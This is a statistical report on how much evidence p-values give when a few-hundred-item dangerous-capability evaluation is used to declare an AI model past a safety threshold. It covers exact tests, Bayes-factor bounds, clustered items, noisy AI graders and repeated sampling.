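# How much evidence a p-value carries when a small evaluation is used to declare an AI model past a dangerous-capability threshold

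## What a threshold declaration claims and what a p-value says about it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause serious harm, such as troubleshooting work on a virus or breaking into a computer network. AI developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide whether to add safeguards, limit access or hold the model back. Some of the tests have only a few hundred questions, so luck alone can shift a score by several percentage points. The usual statistical tool for dealing with luck is the p-value. A p-value of .05 or .001 is often much weaker evidence that a model has crossed a danger threshold than it can appear to be, and how much weaker depends on facts that the p-value doesn't include.

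### From a dangerous ability to a score

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold a model. Developers start by describing that level in words. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 defines CB-1 capabilities as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them to catastrophic effect.

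Nobody can measure that ability directly, because the measurement would itself be an attack. Evaluators instead choose tasks that should get easier for a model as the ability grows, and they set a cutoff on the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind defines capability thresholds at which misuse could occur, then maps each one to a concrete score on a suite of tasks. This score threshold stands in for the capability threshold, but a statistical test can be applied only to the score threshold.

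For CB-1, Anthropic set a threshold of 0.80 on a pair of long virology tasks and 0.221, the average score of human experts, on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory work. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the long tasks and 0.58 on the question set, but it fell below the threshold on a third test, which involves designing DNA that evades screening at gene synthesis companies. The question set is about the size of the small evaluations this report considers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 279 questions in the July 2026 release, 172 of which need images.

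Luck could hardly explain a score of 0.58 against a line of 0.221. Anthropic nonetheless called it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold. The doubt is about whether the score reflects the dangerous ability, and no p-value can reduce it. A model that answers virology questions well may still be unable to get an amateur through a weapons project. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that laboratory guidance from a model does not supply the biological materials or the physical experiments. It asks evaluators to disclose such limits instead of presenting a score as a full measure of real-world risk. One way to allow for the gap between score and ability is to set the line low deliberately. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, an example policy on the website of the evaluation group METR,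 does this on the ground that simple benchmarks are only a rough proxy for risky capabilities.

Developers have to set a threshold before the results come in, because without a specific number there is nothing definite to test. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, want developers to settle thresholds while they design an evaluation, so that experts who later look at the results can agree on whether the model exceeded them. This does not always happen. When Anthropic judged that a later model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what kind of higher number would have led to the opposite judgement.

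### 165 out of 300

In an invented example, an evaluation has 300 items, each marked right or wrong, and a score threshold of 50%. A model answers 165 correctly, or 55%, which is above the threshold. But another 300 items of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score. The developer wants to know the model's true score, meaning the share it would get right over an endless supply of such items. A model with a true score of exactly 50% will score within about three points of 50% roughly two times in three. A model that is not past the threshold could therefore get 165 items right by chance.

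The null hypothesis is the claim that a test can reject, here that the model's true score is at or below 50%. The alternative hypothesis is that the true score is above 50%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

A model with a true score of 50% gets each item right with probability one half, as in tossing a coin, so its chance of exactly k correct answers is C(300, k) × 0.5³⁰⁰, where C(300, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of 300. Summing these chances from k = 165 to k = 300 gives about .047. Statisticians call this a one-sided exact binomial test, one-sided because only high scores count against the null hypothesis. The calculation uses 50% because, of all the true scores the null hypothesis allows, 50% makes a result this high most probable. If the model had got 177 items right, or 59%, the sum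 would start at k = 177 and give about .0011.

Evaluators usually fix a significance level beforehand, most often .05, and reject the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. With 300 items and a level of .05, a model needs at least 165 correct answers, since 164 would give a p-value of about .06. The invented model scored exactly that minimum, and the companion result of 177 is one correct answer short of significance at the .001 level.

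Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The alternative has to be stated because power depends heavily on it. A model with a true score of 60% would reach 165 about 97% of the time. A model with a true score of 55% is also past the threshold, but it would reach 165 only about 52% of the time, so this evaluation would miss nearly half of such models.

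A small p-value also does not mean that a model is far past the line. In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guide for non-statisticians, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) warn that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value if there is enough data. With 3,000 items instead of 300, a score of 51.5% would have given a p-value of about .048.

### Why .047 is not a 4.7% chance

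When a p-value is .047, the chance that the model is not past the threshold can be much higher than 4.7%. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, count treating the p-value as that chance among the misreadings they call the "p value fallacy". They imagine a long run of drug trials in which half the drugs have a negligible effect. Among the trials with a p-value close to .05, at least 23% of the drugs have a negligible effect, and typically the figure is close to 50%.

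The same count works for 1,000 hypothetical AI models that all take the 300-item test. Half have a true score of exactly 50%, so they are not past the line, and half have a true score of 55%. A model at 50% gets exactly 165 right about 1.03% of the time, and a model at 55% does so about 4.63% of the time, so about 5 models at 50% and 23 models at 55% score 165. An evaluator who sees a score of 165 is looking at one of these 28 models, and the chance that it is not past the line is 5 in 28, or 18%, which is almost four times the p-value.

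The p-value of .047 is the chance that a model at 50% scores anywhere from 165 to 300, although this model scored exactly 165. The calculation doesn't use how often models at 55% score 165, or how many models of each kind there are.

Bayes' rule brings both in. The prior probability of a hypothesis is the probability that someone gives it before seeing the data, and the posterior probability is what they should give it afterwards. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. With the null hypothesis on top, as here, a Bayes factor below 1 counts against the null hypothesis. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of the null hypothesis divided by the probability of the alternative:

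posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

For the 1,000 models the Bayes factor is 1.03 ÷ 4.63, or about 0.22. The prior odds are 500 to 500, which is 1. So the posterior odds are 0.22, and dividing 0.22 by 1.22 turns them back into a probability of 18%. The advantage over counting is that the mix of models is now easy to change:

| Models not past the line, before the test | Chance that a model scoring 165 is not past it (p ≈ .047) | Chance that a model scoring 177 is not past it (p ≈ .0011) |
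|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 18% | 2% |
| 90% | 67% | 15% |

If nine in ten models tested are not past the threshold, then declaring a model past it on a statistically significant result of p = .047 is still more likely than not to be a false alarm, meaning that the model is not past the threshold. Under the same assumption, reading p = .0011 as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm understates that chance by a factor of more than 100.

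The figures also depend on the alternative. A true score of 55% makes 165 correct answers most probable, so it is the alternative most favorable to declaring the model past the threshold. If the 500 models past the threshold had a true score of 60%, they would average 180 correct answers. A score of 165 would then be 15 below their average and 15 above the average for the models at 50%, and about equally unusual for both groups. The Bayes factor would be about 1.04, so the "significant" result would barely change the odds. Sellke and colleagues draw the general lesson that knowing data are rare under the null hypothesis is of little use until one knows whether they are also rare under the alternative.

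A fair objection is that the imagined models that are not past the threshold sit exactly on it, where they have the best chance of getting 165 right by luck. Real models would be spread out below it, and a model with a true score of 45% would get exactly 165 right only about once in 9,000 attempts. Someone whose prior is spread evenly over every true score from 0 to 100% would end up with about a 4.2% chance that the model is at or below 50%, which is close to the p-value. The misreading can therefore be nearly right, but only because that prior treats a true score of 5% as no less likely beforehand than one of 50%, which a developer whose last model scored 48% has no reason to believe. Sellke and colleagues limit their results mainly to precise nulls, which are null hypotheses that fix one value or a very narrow range. The same limit applies to the Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound, their formula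 for the smallest Bayes factor that a given p-value allows.

It also matters whether an evaluator reports the p-value itself or only that it was below .05. In the even split between models at 50% and 55%, about 24 of the models at 50% and about 262 of the models at 55% score 165 or more, so around 8% of the models that pass are false alarms. Among those that score exactly 165, 18% are. Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2016), in *Rejection odds and rejection ratios*, compare the two calculations. Before the data come in, the odds that a rejection will be correct are the power divided by the chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, here 52% over 4.7%, or about 11 to 1. Once the data are in, the odds are the Bayes factor, here with the alternative in the numerator, which is about 4.5 to 1 for a score of 165 and 50 to 1 for a score of 177. A developer that has the exact score but quotes 11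 to 1 overstates the evidence from a score of 165 and understates it from a score of 177.

### Surprise, probability and what to do

"Past the threshold, p = .047" sounds like one finding, but it runs together three separate questions.

The p-value measures how surprising this score would be from a model that was only at the threshold. Wasserstein and Lazar accept it as a measure of how badly the data fit a set of assumptions, but they add that the poor fit may come from any of those assumptions, not just the null hypothesis. If some of the 300 items had leaked into the model's training data, a high score would be unsurprising whatever the model's true ability.

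Estimating the probability that the model is past the score threshold requires a prior and an alternative hypothesis as well as the data. The table shows how much this probability can vary for the same p-value. Estimating the probability that the model is past the capability threshold also requires a judgement about how well the test represents the dangerous capability, and adding more items of the same kind will not settle that.

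What the developer should do depends partly on the harm each kind of error could cause. A miss, which is failing to declare a model that is past the threshold, can put a dangerous model into use without the safeguards it needs. Gekker and colleagues note that an evaluation that is too strict can also do harm, by holding back a useful model for no reason and making people less willing to trust the evaluation when a real danger turns up. Two developers could agree that there is a one-in-three chance that a model is past the threshold, and one could reasonably add safeguards while the other did not, if the safeguards were cheap for one and ruinous for the other. Wasserstein and Lazar grant that practical decisions often have to be yes or no, but a p-value alone cannot ensure that the decision is right. A developer does not always need an answer about probability before deciding. With CB-1, Anthropic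 left open whether Mythos 5.1 was past the threshold and applied the safeguards anyway.

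## Getting a valid p-value from a few hundred items

A p-value is valid if, when the null hypothesis is true, it comes out at .05 or below no more than 5% of the time, at .01 or below no more than 1% of the time, and so on. The p-value of .047 for 165 correct answers out of 300 is valid if each item works like a separate coin toss, the score threshold is exactly 50% and the grader marks every answer correctly. Real evaluations often break at least one of these conditions. The p-value that the evaluator calculates as if all three held, called the nominal p-value, is then usually too small, and any probability derived from it will also be wrong.

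### Exact tests and the normal approximation

Many evaluators use a shortcut instead of adding up coin-toss probabilities. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The width of that curve, called the standard error, is roughly how far a score typically lands from the true score. For a model with a true score of 50% on 300 items, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 300), or 2.89 percentage points. A score of 55% is 1.73 standard errors above the 50% threshold. About 4.2% of a normal curve lies beyond that point, so the shortcut gives p = .042, compared with .047 from the exact test.

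Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends this approximation as the first of five practices. The others are to use a larger standard error when questions come in related groups, to ask each question several times, to compare two models question by question, and to calculate power before running the test. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the formulas for all five.

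Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept the need for error bars but object to the first recommendation when a test is small. They checked that recommendation by simulation, where the true score is known. They drew 100 true scores at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this five times. For every test, they calculated confidence intervals by several methods and counted how often each method's interval contained the true score. A 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time.

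With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. A test at the .05 level rejects any value outside the matching 95% interval, so a test based on these intervals would reject a true null hypothesis 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed answers thousands of times, also contained the true score less than 95% of the time.

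Other methods did better. The Wilson interval still uses a normal curve, but it recalculates the standard error for each candidate true score instead of plugging in the observed score. The Clopper–Pearson interval keeps every true score that exact binomial tests fail to reject, which guarantees at least 95% coverage and tends to make the interval wider than it needs to be. A Bayesian can start from a prior spread evenly over all true scores. After 165 right and 135 wrong answers, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + 165 and 1 + 135. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model on unrelated items. For the running example, the choice hardly matters:

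| Method | 164 correct | 165 correct | 95% interval for 165 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial test, Clopper–Pearson interval | .059 | .047 | 49.2% to 60.7% |
| Normal test with the standard error at 50%, Wilson interval | .053 | .042 | 49.3% to 60.5% |
| Beta posterior from an even prior (probability of a true score at or below 50%) | .053 | .042 | 49.3% to 60.5% |
| Normal test and interval with the standard error at the observed score | .052 | .041 | 49.4% to 60.6% |

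All four intervals include 50%, even though 165 is significant at the .05 level. This is because a 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, while the one-sided test puts all 5% on one side. The 90% interval matches the test, and its Clopper–Pearson version starts at 50.1%.

Bowyer and colleagues did not simulate 300 items, and they deliberately set no cutoff above which the approximation becomes safe. Their 92.5% coverage is an average over all possible true scores, including those near 0 and 100%, where the approximation is worst. For example, if a model gets every item right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. For a true score of exactly 50%, the coverage, calculated directly, is 94.3% with either 100 or 300 items.

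With 300 items and a threshold near the middle of the scale, the normal approximation is good enough, but it is unreliable when the threshold is very low. Suppose the tasks are so hard that the threshold is a score of 2%, and a model solves 11 of the 300. The exact p-value is .041. The normal approximation gives .020 if the standard error is calculated at the threshold and .062 if it is calculated at the observed score, so an evaluator could reach either verdict depending on the formula. For a single score on unrelated items, there is little reason to use the approximation, because the exact test takes one line of code.

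The normal approximation does provide a standard error, which an evaluator can enlarge to allow for other sources of noise. The adjusted p-values below therefore start from .042, not .047.

### One regraded item

The number of correct answers is a whole number, so the exact p-value jumps from .059 at 164 correct to .047 at 165. If a reviewer marks one of those 165 answers wrong, the result is no longer significant at the .05 level, although the evidence has barely changed.

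Suppose two graders disagree about five of the 165 answers counted as correct. Counting all five as wrong leaves 160 correct and a p-value of .14. An evaluator who resolves disputes after seeing the total can therefore choose the verdict, so the evaluator has to set the rule for resolving them before seeing it. The report should also give the p-value under both gradings.

The gaps between possible p-values get larger as tests get smaller. With 20 items and a threshold of 50%, 14 correct answers give p = .058 and 15 give p = .021. A test at the .05 level therefore requires 15 correct answers, which lowers its real false-alarm rate to at most 2.1% but makes it miss more models that are past the threshold. With 300 items the real rate is at most 4.7%, so the effect is small.

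### Items that share a source

Writing 300 unrelated questions is hard, so evaluation designers often write several questions about one source, such as a passage of text or a laboratory protocol. A model will tend to get all the questions about a protocol right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understands the protocol. A second question about the same protocol therefore provides less information than a question about a new one.

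Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of items, sᵢ is the score on item i, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. Each product is positive when the model gets both items right or both wrong, so the standard error is larger when the model tends to get items in the same group right or wrong together. In results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one for one reading-comprehension test, 3.05 times for another, and 1.88 times for a set of maths problems that repeats each question in many languages.

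When every group has m items and the correlation between two items in a group is ρ, the correction takes a simple form from survey sampling. The variance, which is the square of the standard error, grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of items by this factor gives the effective number of items. Suppose the 300 items are really 60 groups of 5 with a correlation of .3. The factor is 1 + 4 × .3 = 2.2, which leaves about 136 effective items. The standard error rises from 2.89 to 4.28 points, a score of 55% is only 1.17 standard errors above the threshold, and the p-value is about .12. The model would now need 172 correct answers to reach significance. The stronger result of 177 correct would go from .0011 to about .02.

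How large ρ is in practice varies enormously. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it for two public benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school maths problem from a template, ρ was about .74. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, it was about .037. A correlation of .037 looks negligible, but it can still do damage if the groups are large:

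| How the 300 items are grouped | ρ | Effective items | p-value for 165 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0 | 300 | .042 |
| 60 groups of 5 | .037 | 261 | .053 |
| 12 groups of 25 | .037 | 159 | .10 |
| 60 groups of 5 | .3 | 136 | .12 |
| 60 groups of 5 | .74 | 76 | .19 |

Qiu also measured how ignoring the grouping affects confidence intervals. For samples of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from 100 different templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right score 99% of the time. When the 100 problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the intervals were about as wide, but the scores varied more than three times as much, and coverage fell to 51%.

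An evaluator can estimate ρ from the evaluation's own results if there are many groups, but not reliably if there are few. Qiu tried resampling whole repositories, a standard remedy, on 40 SWE-bench tasks. With tasks from two repositories, the 95% intervals covered the true score 53% of the time. With tasks from one repository they never did, because one repository contains no information about how repositories differ. Using a value of ρ from earlier models' results raised coverage to about 94%. That value describes a typical model, but ρ ranged from .007 to .073 across most of the submissions, so the evaluator should estimate it again for the new model where possible.

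For small grouped tests, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the clustered standard error gave intervals that were too narrow. They got the right coverage only from a Bayesian model in which each group has its own true score, drawn from a beta distribution around the model's overall true score. The number of correct answers in a group then follows a beta-binomial distribution, which is more spread out than the binomial. This method takes a few more lines of code and helps most when there are only a handful of groups.

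### A threshold that is itself an estimate

If a developer sets the score threshold at a fixed number, such as 50%, the threshold has no sampling error. Often, though, the threshold is a human baseline, such as the average score of experts on the same questions, and a different set of experts would have produced a different average. The claim under test is then that the model is no better than experts in general, so the p-value has to account for chance variation in both the model's score and the experts' average.

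Miller's formula for the difference between two independently measured scores does this:

SE(difference) = √(SE²(model) + SE²(baseline))

If ten experts took the test and their scores had a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, the standard error of their average is 9.5/√10, or 3 points. Combining this with the model's standard error of 2.89 points gives 4.16 points. The model's lead of 5 points is then 1.20 standard errors, and the p-value rises from .042 to about .115. If the items also come in 60 groups of 5 with a correlation of .3 within each group, the p-value is about .17.

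With unlimited items, the model's own standard error would shrink to zero, but the baseline's would still be 3 points, and a lead of 5 points would still have a p-value of .048. Only testing more experts would reduce the baseline's error. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust. An error of several points in the baseline hardly matters when the gap is very wide, as it is for Mythos 5.1 on the Virology Capabilities Test.

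When the baseline is an earlier model, the evaluator can measure the difference more precisely by giving both models the same items. Suppose the earlier model got 150 of the 300 right. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error of 4.08 points for the difference and a p-value of about .11. But questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out in an item-by-item comparison. Anthropic reports correlations of .3 to .7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. With a correlation of .5, the standard error falls back to 2.89 points and the p-value to .042.

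### Graders that make mistakes

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but evaluators increasingly use another AI model to mark open-ended ones. If that model marks too many wrong answers as correct, it can push the tested model's score over the threshold.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a correction. Their test is for certifying that a model is safe, so their null hypothesis is that its failure rate is at or above a limit. The same algebra works in the other direction, for a score that has to exceed a threshold. Experts first grade a small calibration set of answers that the judge has also graded. From this the evaluator estimates two rates: how often the judge accepts a correct answer and how often it accepts a wrong one. A model whose true score is exactly at the threshold should then receive a judged score of

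(rate for wrong answers) + (rate for correct answers − rate for wrong answers) × threshold

If the judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, it will accept 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.50, or 52.5%, of the answers from a model with a true score of 50%. The 165 accepted answers therefore have to be tested against 52.5% instead of 50%, which gives a p-value of .19.

That still treats the judge's two rates as known. Feng and colleagues add a term to the standard error for the uncertainty in each. If the calibration set has 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, the p-value rises to .26, and the model would need 177 accepted answers for significance at the .05 level. The uncertainty matters even if the judge errs equally often in both directions. With an error rate of 5% each way, the errors balance at a true score of 50% and the threshold does not change, but uncertainty about the rates raises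 the p-value from .042 to .08.

Grading error can also make the nominal p-value too large. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would get a judged score of 47.5% on average. If those rates were known exactly, a judged score of 55% would then have a p-value of about .005. An evaluator who took the judge's marks at face value would get a larger p-value and understate the evidence of dangerous capability.

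Feng and colleagues' theorem lets the false certification rate exceed the chosen level by an amount that shrinks as the judged and calibration sets grow, although they describe their test as guaranteeing control of that rate in finite samples. Their main synthetic experiment paired 100 human-graded answers with 10,000 judged ones, and the gain comes from having so many more judged answers. An evaluator who has 300 items and can afford experts for 100 should consider paying for the other 200. The correction also relies on the judge being as accurate on the new model's answers as on the calibration answers, which is doubtful if the calibration answers came from a weaker model that made more obvious mistakes.

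### Asking the same items again

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often ask it several times. Ten answers to each of 300 items make 3,000 answers, but treating them as 3,000 independent answers would make the standard error too small. If 55% of them were correct, the formula would give a standard error of 0.91 points and a p-value of about 2 in 100 million.

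This is wrong because a score varies for two reasons. The model may get lucky or unlucky on a given item, and the test may happen to contain items that suit the model. Miller separates the two. If x is the model's long-run success rate on an item, σ² is the variance of a single answer to that item, and the model answers each of n items K times, the variance of the overall score is

(Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n

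Raising K shrinks only the second term. Suppose the success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across items. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and the average σ² is 1/6. With one answer per item, the standard error is 2.89 points, as before. With ten, it is 1.83 points, and an average of 55% has a p-value of about .003. No number of answers per item can bring the standard error below 1.67 points. If the model always succeeds on some items and always fails on the others, repeats add no information and the p-value stays at .042.

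A test with very few items can look adequate if each item is answered many times. If the "300 answers" in a report are ten answers to each of 30 items, the same arithmetic gives 55% correct a p-value of about .19, again assuming evenly spread success rates. The remedy is to average the answers to each item first and calculate the standard error from those averages, or to treat the repeated answers to an item as a group. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing evaluation results, can handle the grouping. Counting an item as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is not the same as averaging. It produces a higher score, which needs its own threshold. An evaluator also should not try several prompts or settings on the same items and test only the best result, because that too makes the nominal p-value too small.

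Some evaluators try to remove the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how much its answers vary. Miller advises against this. In an idealised true-or-false test, a model at temperature zero always succeeds on an item it would get right 60% of the time at the normal setting, and always fails on one it would get right 40% of the time. This triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. In the running example, the smallest standard error that repeated sampling could reach would rise from 1.67 back to 2.89 points.

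Whether the choice of items should count as a source of random error depends on the claim. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. For benchmark accuracy, the only noise comes from the model varying its answers to the same question, and enough repeats can remove nearly all of it. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A score threshold that stands in for a dangerous ability needs to be based on generalized accuracy, because someone planning an attack will ask questions beyond the 300 on the test.

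NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In an analysis of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also shows where repeated sampling is most useful. The tested models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems, but they answered individual logic problems less consistently. Repeated sampling would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the logic score more, while the table score would benefit more from new questions.

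## Converting a p-value into a lower bound on the probability of the null hypothesis

An evaluator with a valid p-value needs an alternative hypothesis to calculate a Bayes factor, and often has no good way to choose one. The Sellke–Bayarri–Berger bound avoids this choice by using the alternative, from a broad class, that makes the observed p-value the strongest evidence against the null hypothesis. Every other alternative in the class leaves the null hypothesis at least as probable.

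The bound is for precise nulls and does not carry over directly to a one-sided null such as "50% or below", so the running example changes slightly here. Suppose the developer has updated a model whose true score was 50%, and the update may not have affected the ability being tested. The null hypothesis is that the true score is still 50%, and the alternative is that it has gone up. The p-values are still .047 for 165 correct answers and .0011 for 177.

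### Deriving the bound

If the null hypothesis is true, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It lands between .04 and .05 one time in a hundred, and between .90 and .91 just as often. Its density, meaning the probability per unit of length, is therefore 1 everywhere. (With 300 right-or-wrong items the p-value moves in small jumps, so this is a close approximation.)

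If the alternative is true, small p-values should be more common than large ones. Sellke and colleagues describe this with a simple family of densities:

f(p) = ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ above 0 and at most 1

When ξ is 1, this density is flat, as it is under the null hypothesis. As ξ gets smaller, more of the p-values fall near zero. The chance of a p-value below .05 is .05^ξ, which is 22% when ξ is .5 and 55% when ξ is .2, so a smaller ξ corresponds to a more powerful test.

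The Bayes factor is the density under the null hypothesis divided by the density under the alternative, or 1/(ξp^(ξ−1)). It is smallest where ξp^(ξ−1) is largest. Setting the derivative with respect to ξ equal to zero gives

p^(ξ−1) × (1 + ξ ln p) = 0, so ξ = −1/ln p

Raising p to the power −1/ln p gives 1/e, whatever p is. Putting this value of ξ back into the density therefore gives 1/(−e·p·ln p), and the smallest Bayes factor is

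−e · p · ln(p)

For p = .05, ln p is about −3, so the least favorable ξ is about .33. The density at .05 is then 2.46 under the alternative and 1 under the null hypothesis, so the Bayes factor is 1/2.46, or .407. An evaluator who spreads a prior over several values of ξ can't get a Bayes factor below .407, because the average of the densities can't exceed the largest one. For p-values above 1/e, or about .37, the least favorable ξ is 1 and the bound is 1, which means no evidence either way.

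The value of ξ in the formula depends on the observed p-value, so no single alternative reaches the bound at every p. For the same reason, 1 divided by the bound is not an e-value, which is a measure of evidence that evaluators can multiply across successive tests.

Multiplying the bound by the prior odds gives the lowest probability that the null hypothesis can still have:

| p-value | Smallest Bayes factor | Lowest probability of the null, starting from 50% | Lowest probability of the null, starting from 90% |
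|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | .407 | 28.9% | 79% |
| .01 | .125 | 11.1% | 53% |
| .005 | .072 | 6.7% | 39% |
| .001 | .0188 | 1.84% | 14% |

For the updated model, a score of 165 gives a bound of .39. If the developer initially thought there was a 50% chance that the update had no effect, that chance is still at least 28% after a score of 165 and at least 2% after a score of 177. If the developer was initially 90% sure of no effect, these minimums are 78% and 15%.

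To lower the probability of the null hypothesis from 50% to 5%, the Bayes factor has to be 5/95, or .053, and the p-value has to be about .0034. On the 300-item test, that takes 174 correct answers instead of 165. Even the .005 level that some statisticians have proposed is not quite strict enough.

### A more general argument

Real tests do not produce p-values that follow ξp^(ξ−1) exactly, so Sellke and colleagues also prove the bound from a weaker assumption. They work with Y = −ln p, which grows as the p-value shrinks, from 3.0 at p = .05 to 6.9 at p = .001.

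We can treat Y as the lifetime of a machine part. The failure rate h(y) is the chance per unit of time that a part that has lasted until y fails at that moment. Under the null hypothesis, h(y) is always 1, as for a part that never ages. Under the alternative, we assume that h(y) never rises as y increases.

The assumption concerns the share of p-values below a given cutoff that are also below half that cutoff. Under the null hypothesis, this share is always one half. Under the alternative, the assumption requires the share to stay the same or grow as the cutoff approaches zero. For example, it could be 60% for a cutoff of .05 and 70% for a cutoff of .005, but not the reverse.

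The proof takes three steps:

1. The density of Y at y is the failure rate h(y) times the probability of lasting until y.
2. The failure rate was at least h(y) at every earlier point, so the probability of lasting until y is at most e^(−y·h(y)).
3. The density is therefore at most h(y)·e^(−y·h(y)). This is largest when h(y) = 1/y, where it equals 1/(e·y).

The density of Y under the null hypothesis is e^(−y), so the Bayes factor is at least e·y·e^(−y). Replacing y with −ln p turns this back into −e·p·ln(p).

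Whether a real test meets the assumption depends on the alternative hypothesis. Sellke and colleagues plotted the relevant function for normally distributed data and a normal prior centered on the null value, and saw no violation at several prior widths. In *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, Sellke (2017) cites a theorem about the normal curve that proves the assumption holds in this case. He also notes that Vovk had published an equivalent formula in 1993.

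The formula needs a separate check when items are scored right or wrong. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) directly calculated the minimum probability of the null hypothesis for binomial tests of 10 to 50 trials. They found minimums of 22% to 29% at p-values near .05, for alternatives distributed symmetrically around the null value on a suitable scale and less likely the farther they are from it. The formula gives 28.9% at .05, so it is about right for small tests but can be several percentage points too high.

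### The bound as an error rate

Someone who objects to prior probabilities can read the same number as a conditional error rate, which is how often the test is wrong among results with similar strength of evidence. The usual false-alarm rate of a test at the .05 level is the same for every significant result, whether the p-value was .049 or .00001.

Sellke and colleagues form the groups by calculating one p-value against the null hypothesis and another against the alternative. The test rejects whichever hypothesis has the smaller p-value, and the larger p-value determines the group. When the null hypothesis is true, the error rate within a group is B/(1 + B), where B is the Bayes factor. This equals the posterior probability of the null hypothesis at even prior odds. When p = .05, it is at least 28.9% for every value of ξ.

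The result depends on how the groups are formed. Sellke and colleagues tried four rules on the alternative with ξ = .5. At p = .05, their preferred rule gives an error rate of 31%, and the others give 22%, 33% and 100%, all far above 5%. They had reasons to reject the others. The rule that gives 22%, for example, assigns an error rate of 50% to every decision to accept the null hypothesis, however well the data fit it. But a frequentist, who defines probability by long-run frequency, could accept the general method and still dispute the 28.9%. Frequentists also usually want an upper limit on an error rate, and the bound gives only a lower limit.

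### The simulated drug trials

Sellke and colleagues show the same problem by simulating drug trials and counting the results, without any formula for the p-values. A computer generates normally distributed data for each drug and calculates a two-sided p-value, which counts large differences in either direction. It then keeps only the trials with p-values in a narrow band, such as .049 to .050, and counts how many of those drugs had a negligible effect.

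When half of the drugs are duds, at least 23% of the results near p = .05 come from duds, and typically close to 50% do. Near p = .01, the share is at least 7% and typically about 15%. The minimum near p = .05 falls to 12% if a third of the drugs are duds and rises to 35% if two thirds are.

These minimums hold for any effect sizes, because real effects seldom produce p-values near .05. Under the null hypothesis, 1% of p-values fall between .04 and .05. If every working drug has an effect of two standard errors, 3.7% of their p-values fall there, which is about the maximum. Larger effects make such p-values rarer, because they usually produce much smaller ones. With an effect of four standard errors, a p-value between .04 and .05 is about half as likely as it would be from a drug with no effect. On the 300-item test, an effect of four standard errors corresponds to a true score of about 61.5%,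 and a model that good would seldom score as low as 55%.

The simulation's 23% is lower than the formula's 28.9% because the simulation allows every working drug to have the same effect, set at the size that makes the null hypothesis least probable. The formula's assumption about failure rates excludes that case.

### Why "p = .049" and "p below .05" differ

If the computer keeps every trial with a p-value below .05, instead of only those near .05, the minimum share in which the null hypothesis is true falls from 23% to 4.8%. Sellke and colleagues call it "an egregious mistake" to report "p below .05" when the p-value was .049.

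The 4.8% comes from comparing the 5% chance that a dud reaches significance with the nearly 100% chance that a drug with a very large effect does, which gives odds of 20 to 1. But drugs with effects that large would mostly have p-values far below .001. Someone who observes .049 and quotes odds of 20 to 1 is counting evidence from much smaller p-values that they did not observe.

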